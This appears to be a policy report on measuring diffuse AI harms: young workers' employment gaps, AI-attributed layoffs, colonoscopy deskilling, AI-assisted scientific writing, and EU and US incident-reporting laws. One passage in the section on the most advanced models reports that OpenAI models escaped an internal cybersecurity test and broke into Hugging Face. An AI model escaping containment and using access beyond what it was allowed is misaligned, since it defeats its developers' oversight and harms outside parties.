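*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* put the shortfall at 13 per cent in August 2025 and 16 per cent in its November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), after adjusting for changes affecting a whole firm. The study's latest headline figure, 19 per cent, is not directly comparable because it comes from a simpler measure, which showed a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent in June 2026. The adjusted estimate has become less certain since the researchers added new data and improved how they matched job titles to occupations. With the original rules for selecting firms, the estimated fall for the most exposed group shrank from about 11 to 5 per cent and is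 no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for the next most exposed group rose from 10 to 12 per cent.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. To test this and other explanations, the economists compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for other differences between them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth.

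| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes little difference to the gap. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those changes mostly affected industries that make goods. But the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

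A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic does not explain the gap either, since leaving out computer occupations or technology firms hardly changes it. This also makes it less likely that the gap comes from a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive.

Offshoring is harder to rule out. If people can do a job from home, people in another country may be able to do it too, so the economists looked separately at in-person jobs, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in those in-person jobs that were more exposed to AI, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation.

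Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler had found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work disappeared. One difference between the studies is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a rating of each role's seniority.

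Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has the largest effect, halving the gap in one sample and cutting it by more than two thirds in the other. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work, the smaller estimates are more accurate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. These possibilities are hard to separate with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

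A general slowdown in hiring could also produce a gap. Suppose that every year 250 graduates enter office jobs at 22 and 250 school leavers enter warehouse jobs at 18, and that they all stay. Each kind of work employs 1,000 people aged 22 to 25. If hiring falls by a fifth in both, four years later the offices will employ only 800 people of that age, while the warehouses will still employ 1,000 because they hired them before the slowdown. The economists respond that they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the figures for the younger group are more volatile.

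The economists' most direct evidence for AI's role comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the chatbot, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. The fall was much smaller for workers in their thirties and almost absent for those over 40. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the usage data cover only one company's chatbot, and the economists say that none of their findings is an estimate of what AI caused.

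### The choice of baseline year

The occupations most exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, because people in office jobs could keep working. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. It fell back to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and kept falling. The size of the measured decline therefore depends on the starting date.

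| Baseline | Relative fall by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 17 points |
| Mid-2020 | 30 points |
| November 2022 | 18 points |

Measuring the fall from mid-2020 makes it look nearly twice as large, but 13 of the 30 points came before ChatGPT was released. The other two baselines give almost the same result, which supports the economists' choice of November 2022.

A sceptic could still object that the baseline should be a trend instead of a level. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release, or about 5.4 points a year, and 18 points in the 43 months after it, or about 5.0 points a year. Anyone who had expected the earlier decline to continue at the same rate would find no excess decline after the release.

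Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that exposed occupations have fallen below their pre-pandemic position, not just returned to it. This is a good argument against the boom as a complete explanation, since a correction should have stopped in late 2022. It is a weaker argument against a slower change that began before ChatGPT, and the longer paper accepts remote work and disrupted education as plausible contributors.

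### Other records

The firms in ADP's payroll records are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the gap may be smaller in the country as a whole. ADP's records show a difference of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference for 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

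The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the differences were 21 and 23 points. But in education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points more in the most exposed jobs, while ADP shows it growing 7.4 points less. Part of the disagreement arises because the Census Bureau had revised how it estimates immigration, which changed the population totals behind the survey. Using the raw number of respondents instead raises the survey's overall gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. Young workers may also have moved to small firms outside ADP's sample.

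According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have also found less hiring of young people in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, but it reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment that could be linked to AI. A general slowdown among young people is weak evidence by itself, because hiring in ADP's records fell at every level of exposure. Only a comparison between more and less exposed occupations can show whether AI might be involved.

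An Irish government report, described in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, also found that AI had affected hiring more than it had displaced existing workers. If that is generally true, counting layoffs will miss most of the harm.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. The count excludes hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. Goldman's model of AI's net effect on employment in affected industries estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

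Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中財网, gives Challenger's November figure as 20,992. AI's effect on work is very unlikely to have fallen by 97 per cent in five months and then risen sixteenfold in one.

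The monthly figures swing partly because they count job cuts when employers announce them, so a single month's total can include jobs that will disappear over several years. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, mentions Procter & Gamble's plan, announced in November, to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

Employers also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A company that says it is automating may sound better managed than one that has lost customers or hired too many people. The French Treasury says that companies sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons for redundancies.

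Impressing investors may be a weaker motive than it used to be. Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs* summarises a Goldman analysis in which share prices fell by an average of 2 per cent after recent layoff announcements, and fell even when companies attributed the cuts to automation.

Other incentives discourage employers from blaming AI for layoffs. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), the head of the software company warns of "real reputational risk" for employers who do so. Remaining staff may also fear that they are next.

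Even an honest employer may not know which reason to give for a layoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A firm that installs software this year and dismisses the staff it replaced in the next recession can truthfully cite either automation or the recession. Farr and Chadwick faced the same problem in deciding whether to attribute deaths to hunger or fever.

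Some companies may also cut staff to pay for AI before it can do any of their work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that AI was replacing the money for jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs. A stricter case definition would exclude such cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the data company Lightcast that employers' plans must name the work that AI changes. If the count included only cuts for which employers had named that work, an outsider could check whether the work had changed.

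### New York's tick-box

In March 2025 New York became the first American state to include a question about automation on an official layoff form. The state's WARN Act usually requires large employers to give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs. The notice form now has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers who tick it must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and that none of them ticked the box.

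If 5 per cent of such companies had ticked the box on average, the chance of getting none out of 160 would be less than one in 3,000. Yet *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives AI's share of all announced American job cuts as 21 per cent for January to November 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and because one counts companies while the other counts jobs, so a few large employers could account for much of the 21 per cent. Still, the zero suggests that employers answer differently when they write to a regulator than when they choose what to announce.

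The form may also be unclear. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the box as mandatory, but a lawyer quoted by Giella says employers still need guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. The thresholds also exclude many layoffs. Apart from site closures and a few other cases, an employer must file a notice only if it dismisses at least 25 full-time workers who make up at least a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 altogether. A firm with 1,000 people in one building could therefore dismiss 200 of them without filing a notice.

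Congress is considering a national version. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of the House of Representatives introduced their own version in June 2026. Giella explains that private companies and federal agencies would have to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. One of the House sponsors says the data would also cover changes in hiring. If it covered only layoffs, it would miss firms that stop hiring without laying anyone off, which is the main omission in New York's version.

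A second New York bill is meant to fill this gap. It would require employers with more than 50 staff, and all listed companies, to report each year on layoffs, shorter hours, new hires and unfilled posts that resulted from AI, according to a Taiwanese report (林, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*, 2026). The state legislature passed the bill in June 2026, but its supporters were still asking the governor to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Employers would still have to decide which vacancies they would have filled without AI, so the incentives to exaggerate or conceal would remain.

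### What statistical agencies would have to add

An agency can avoid relying on employers' explanations by asking firms whether they use AI, as the US Census Bureau already does in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the latest results that Lichtenberg reports, 25.0 per cent of workplaces used AI and another 28.2 per cent expected to within six months. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover use in "any business function", so the new figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Asking half the firms the old question and half the new one for a few months would have shown how much of any jump came from the wording.

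A Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, carried out between February and April 2026, found that 67 per cent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The share rose with firm size, from 64 per cent of firms with 20 to 49 employees to 83 per cent of those with 1,000 or more. The survey leaves out the smallest firms, shops and wholesalers, and its total includes firms that are only experimenting, so the result does not mean that French business is far ahead of American business. The survey's separate categories for experimental, limited and intensive use are more helpful for measuring exposure than a yes-or-no answer.

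Neither survey's published figures show which employees use AI. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has automated its whole customer-service department could both report using AI. ADP's records give each worker's age and occupation, but ADP removes firms' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match the records to data on which firms had adopted AI. They used Claude's popularity in each state as a proxy instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people used Claude most.

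A statistical agency could itself link firms' AI use to their hiring and publish only totals. It would need to ask firms when they began using AI, in which occupations and for which tasks, and then match the answers to payroll records that include age, occupation and hiring dates. Researchers could then check, for example, whether firms that had automated bookkeeping hired fewer 22-year-old bookkeepers than similar firms that had not.

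Researchers would still have to account for differences between the firms. In a survey of euro-area companies, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may have helped them grow, or growing firms may have had more money to spend on it. Recording employment for several years before each firm adopted AI would help to separate these explanations. It would also let researchers see whether hiring was already falling, which the dispute over the baseline year has left unsettled.

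## Skills and writing: changes that nobody reports

People know when they fail to get a job, even if they can't tell whether AI was the reason, but they seldom notice when they lose a skill or when their writing becomes more like everyone else's. They therefore have nothing to report, and researchers can detect these changes only by comparing people's current work with records from before AI arrived. Researchers have done this with colonoscopies and with summaries of medical papers.

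### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. The most important are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if not removed. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. It is a common measure of quality because patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can now mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera passes them.

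When a doctor misses an adenoma, neither the doctor nor the patient knows it was there. Ladabaum (2023), writing about routine use of AI software that detects polyps during colonoscopy, feared an "unconscious degradation" in how thoroughly doctors examine the bowel, because they expect the software to make up for it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an effect at four Polish centres taking part in a trial. The centres introduced the AI software in November and December 2021 and then used it on some days but not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers reviewed reports of diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before the change and three months after. They left out the first 100 done at each centre after the change, when doctors were still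 getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. The difference is about two patients per doctor over three months, which none of them was likely to notice.

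### What else could have lowered the rate

Because the study compared two periods, anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The number of patients changed most. The centres did 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software on. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier schedule might have left doctors tired or short of time.

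Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced one kind of colonoscopy with another instead of working much harder. But the people from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas than the patients the centres saw earlier.

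The differences the researchers could measure do not explain the fall. Among patients examined without AI, the share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38 per cent in the first period to 45 per cent in the second, which should have raised the rate. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age alone to lower the rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, far more than a fall of three years in the median age suggests.

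After adjusting for sex and age group, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower once the software arrived, equivalent to a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to about 21.5 per cent. They could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The Polish doctors also found adenomas less often with the software on than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. In 20 earlier randomised trials, by contrast, such software raised detection by about 8 points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the study exaggerates the harm to the doctors' skills. Or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully, whether the software was on or off. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right.

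Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suggest that people who rely on software become less focused when they have to decide without it, and The Hospitalist quotes them as seeing "a genuine change in behavior". A habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as dangerous whatever the cause.

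Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed a less worrying interpretation called skill reallocation. Doctors may put less effort into spotting polyps and more into other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. Some of the Polish figures fit this. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, and doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight afterwards. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for these figures to rule out a moderate decline.

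In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### Later studies of doctors' skills

The closest thing to a repeat of the study comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. It used a national register that records whether the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

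| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results without the software changed significantly. This is compatible with the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their study could also have missed a real loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

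*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single centre in Japan that had detection software in half its rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without it. But doctors can improve over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the team included developers of the software.

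*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports from the study's data that doctors without the software found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is no longer a reliable measure of quality, because software can raise it by finding growths that matter little while doctors miss dangerous ones.

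An American study had the comparison group that the Polish one lacked. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) used records from the health service for military veterans, which had given the software to randomly chosen sites. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 sites with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the 97 without it. The sites without the software show roughly what would have happened anyway, so the software seems to have added about 4.9 percentage points.

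Data from similar Polish centres without the software would have shown whether detection also fell there when screening stopped. The American study does not show what happened to doctors' own skills, which "remains undetermined" according to the paper. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

### Counting excess words

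Chatbots use some words more than people do. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to estimate how many scientists write with the help of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper adapts a method from studies of excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years, whereas Farr had used healthy districts as his baseline.

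The researchers collected 15.1 million abstracts, the short summaries of scientific papers, published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to get an expected share for 2024, and subtracted:

excess = observed share − expected share

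They did not use 2023 for the trend because ChatGPT could already have affected it.

In 2024 "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, but it was still rare. "Potential" was more useful for estimating AI use, because the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If AI caused the whole excess, writers must have used it for at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts.

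A word can also become popular because scientists have a new subject. In earlier years, most of the words that suddenly spread were nouns, such as "zika" and "coronavirus". In 2024, they were mostly style words, such as "crucial", "notably" and "showcasing". A new subject would not explain why thousands of scientists started using these words, so AI is the likelier cause.

The researchers also counted abstracts with at least one word from a list, because many AI-assisted abstracts do not contain "potential". A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a list of ten common words gave 13.4. They published the average, 13.5 per cent, as the minimum share of 2024 abstracts written with AI, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), had data only up to June and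 put the minimum at 10 per cent.

The newest update, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), gets a higher minimum from the same kind of count. In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. The excess is 17 points, but the true share of AI-assisted abstracts must be larger, because some of their authors would have used "these" anyway:

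minimum share = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

To check this, suppose that AI helped with 25 of every 100 abstracts and put "these" into all of them. About a third of the other 75 would contain it too, for a total of 50. If AI put the word into only some of the abstracts it helped with, it must have helped with more than 25 to produce the same total.

The researchers then chose the list of words that gave the highest reliable minimum, and treated the result as an estimate of actual use. In a simulation where they knew the right answer, this method came within 2 percentage points of it. They applied it to about 1.2 million open-access papers, with these results:

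| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

By the newer method, AI use roughly doubled between 2024 and December 2025. Comparing the earlier figure of 13.5 per cent for 2024 with 68 per cent for December 2025 would make the growth look fivefold. The 89 per cent is the share of papers that showed signs of AI in at least one section, and does not mean that AI wrote most of their text. Surveys give some support to these high figures. In one from mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

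### Why the signal fades

The estimate depends on knowing how scientists would write without AI, which becomes harder to guess each year. Holzwarth and colleagues extended the 2018–2022 trend to 2025, and they accept that this becomes less reliable with time. People who read a lot of AI-assisted text may themselves start using words typical of AI, and there is some evidence that this is happening in speech. Others now avoid words such as "delve" because these have become a sign of AI. Newer models may also tend to use different words, which a list drawn from 2024 abstracts would miss.

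A small error in the baseline can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that without AI, 84 per cent of papers would have contained at least one word on a list, and that 95 per cent actually do. The formula gives 11 ÷ 16, or 69 per cent. If people had picked up enough of these words from their reading to make the true baseline 88 per cent, the correct estimate would be 7 ÷ 12, or 58 per cent.

Even a perfect estimate would measure how many papers used AI, not how much harm resulted. A scientist who asks a chatbot to correct their English counts the same as a fraudster who uses one to invent a study. The estimated share of AI-assisted papers in 2025 was 85 per cent in South Korea and 28 per cent in Britain, and much of that difference may reflect useful help with a foreign language. British authors may also be better at noticing and removing a chatbot's odd phrases, which would lower Britain's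 estimate.

The study's evidence that scientists now write more alike is closer to a measure of harm. In 2022, 92 per cent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one word from a fixed list of words that AI favours, compared with 79 per cent of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96 and 95 per cent. This may overstate the convergence, because the list covers only words that AI favours and two figures so close to 100 per cent cannot be far apart. Scientists who use the same words can also still disagree. To detect a loss of original thinking, researchers would have to compare the ideas in papers from before and after 2022.

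### Records from before AI

The Polish centres wrote their reports to document patients' care, and PubMed lists abstracts so that people can find papers. Neither set of records was meant for studying AI, but both were kept routinely, as the death registers were, and began before AI arrived. Researchers could therefore use them to look for changes that nobody had complained about.

Records kept for other purposes often lack information that researchers later need. The Polish reports did not give the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they had begun to hurry. The study also had a short baseline and compared autumn with winter. *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal variation as one possible explanation for the fall in detection. Records from several earlier years could show whether detection usually falls in winter.

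Some comparisons are no longer possible. Poland's screening programme stopped a few weeks after the four centres introduced the software and did not resume until December 2022, so it could not supply continuous data from before and after the change. Researchers can still study old abstracts, but they can hardly find a group of scientists today who neither use AI nor read papers written with it.

Data on how doctors perform without AI could also disappear. The Polish researchers could collect it only because the software was repeatedly switched off during the trial. A centre that leaves the software on permanently will have no such data, so nobody will know how well its doctors would cope if it failed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods without AI and auditing results with and without it separately.

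Switching the software off on some days does not restore the original baseline, though. In the Polish study, detection with the software was 2.9 percentage points higher than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the software was introduced. A trial that began after doctors were used to the software would measure only the first difference, so the software would appear to help. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI if the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it.

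New doctors may never have a baseline for their performance without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) note in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that a growing number learn colonoscopy with AI from the start. Their study of six doctors suggests that this training may improve later performance, but such comparisons need colleagues who trained without AI, and there will be fewer of them each year. Hospitals that have not yet bought the software can still record a few years of results without it and have some trainees learn without it long enough to compare the two groups.

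## What current reporting laws capture

The new AI reporting laws mostly require AI companies to report individual accidents, and lawmakers had sudden, serious ones in mind. None of the laws requires a hospital to record how well its doctors work without AI. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted three such laws: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had also listed China, so the total depends on what counts as an AI reporting law. The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026. Two other sets of rules, on companion chatbots in California and on large online platforms in the EU, come closer to measuring diffuse harm.

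Three examples can test what each law would catch. In the first, doctors who use software to spot polyps become worse at spotting them without it, as may have happened in Poland. In the second, a chatbot with 10 million users raises the number of its users who need hospital treatment for self-harm from 20,000 to 21,000 a year. In the third, firms that use AI hire eight graduates where they used to hire ten. The figures in the second and third examples are invented.

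### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and AI in many medical devices. A company that provides such a system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened (European Commission, *Article 73*). The company has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement". The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or to say how many people use the system.

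The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

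For diffuse harm, the larger problem is proving the cause. A company must report once it has established a causal link with its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In the self-harm example, the chatbot caused 1,000 of the 21,000 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 1 in 21. A company that knew about every case could decide that none of them met the test, and it would be wrong 1,000 times. (Article 73 would probably not apply to this chatbot anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include companionship or general advice.)

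The Commission had to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for consultation that September, and *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the aims. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the draft's examples of a malfunction include a significant drop in accuracy. That might cover a gradual decline in the software's performance, but not in doctors' performance.

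Polyp-detection software is a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Other incidents fall under the EU's 2017 medical-device regulation, which suits slow harms better. Its Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents over the level they forecast. Article 86 also requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to write periodic safety reports that give sales, the estimated number of people using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. European law therefore already requires a baseline and a denominator for one kind of AI. But these rules would probably miss a decline like the one in Poland, because the doctors overlooked the polyps while the software was switched off.

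Article 72 of the AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The Commission was originally going to impose a common template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give companies more flexibility. As a result, two companies can measure the same harm in different ways, so nobody can add their results together.

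The amendment also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, along with most of the duties that follow. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone them by name, but they have little to apply to until the rules on what is high-risk take effect.

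The Act will generally cover a high-risk system already on the market at the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Hiring software released in 2025 and never redesigned could keep ranking applicants without its maker ever having to report an incident. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

### The most advanced models

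Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones, including those behind the popular chatbots. Their makers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of systemic risk reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes effects on public health and on society as a whole. A diffuse harm could easily fit that definition, but only a serious incident triggers the duty to report.

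According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a voluntary code of practice gives companies 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, including mental health. The company then updates its report every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

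The code's reporting form is better suited to slow harms than Article 73. Companies use it to report the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations, and the group of people affected. They also report any patterns in their monitoring data that seem connected with the incident, such as total numbers of near misses, and may group similar incidents. Among the general AI laws, this comes closest to a request for a total. But a company has to describe a pattern only when it already has a serious incident to report, and in the self-harm example the pattern would be the only evidence of one.

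The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to its page on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first test concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,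 2026).

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and sooner if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

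SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes diffuse harm. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the definition covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime committed by an AI acting on its own, or loss of control. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot killed one in every 100,000 of its 10 million users. The 100 deaths would be twice the threshold, but they would fall outside the definition because each would be a separate incident.

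The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require usage figures. Members of the public can also file reports. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that officials can share them with legislators and the governor after removing what companies call trade secrets, and that the office will publish a yearly report starting in 2027.

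New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The form has the same four items, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A shorter deadline helps an official who has to warn hospitals about an attack, but it doesn't help with a harm that takes five years to appear and has no single date to enter on the form.

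### Crisis referrals in California

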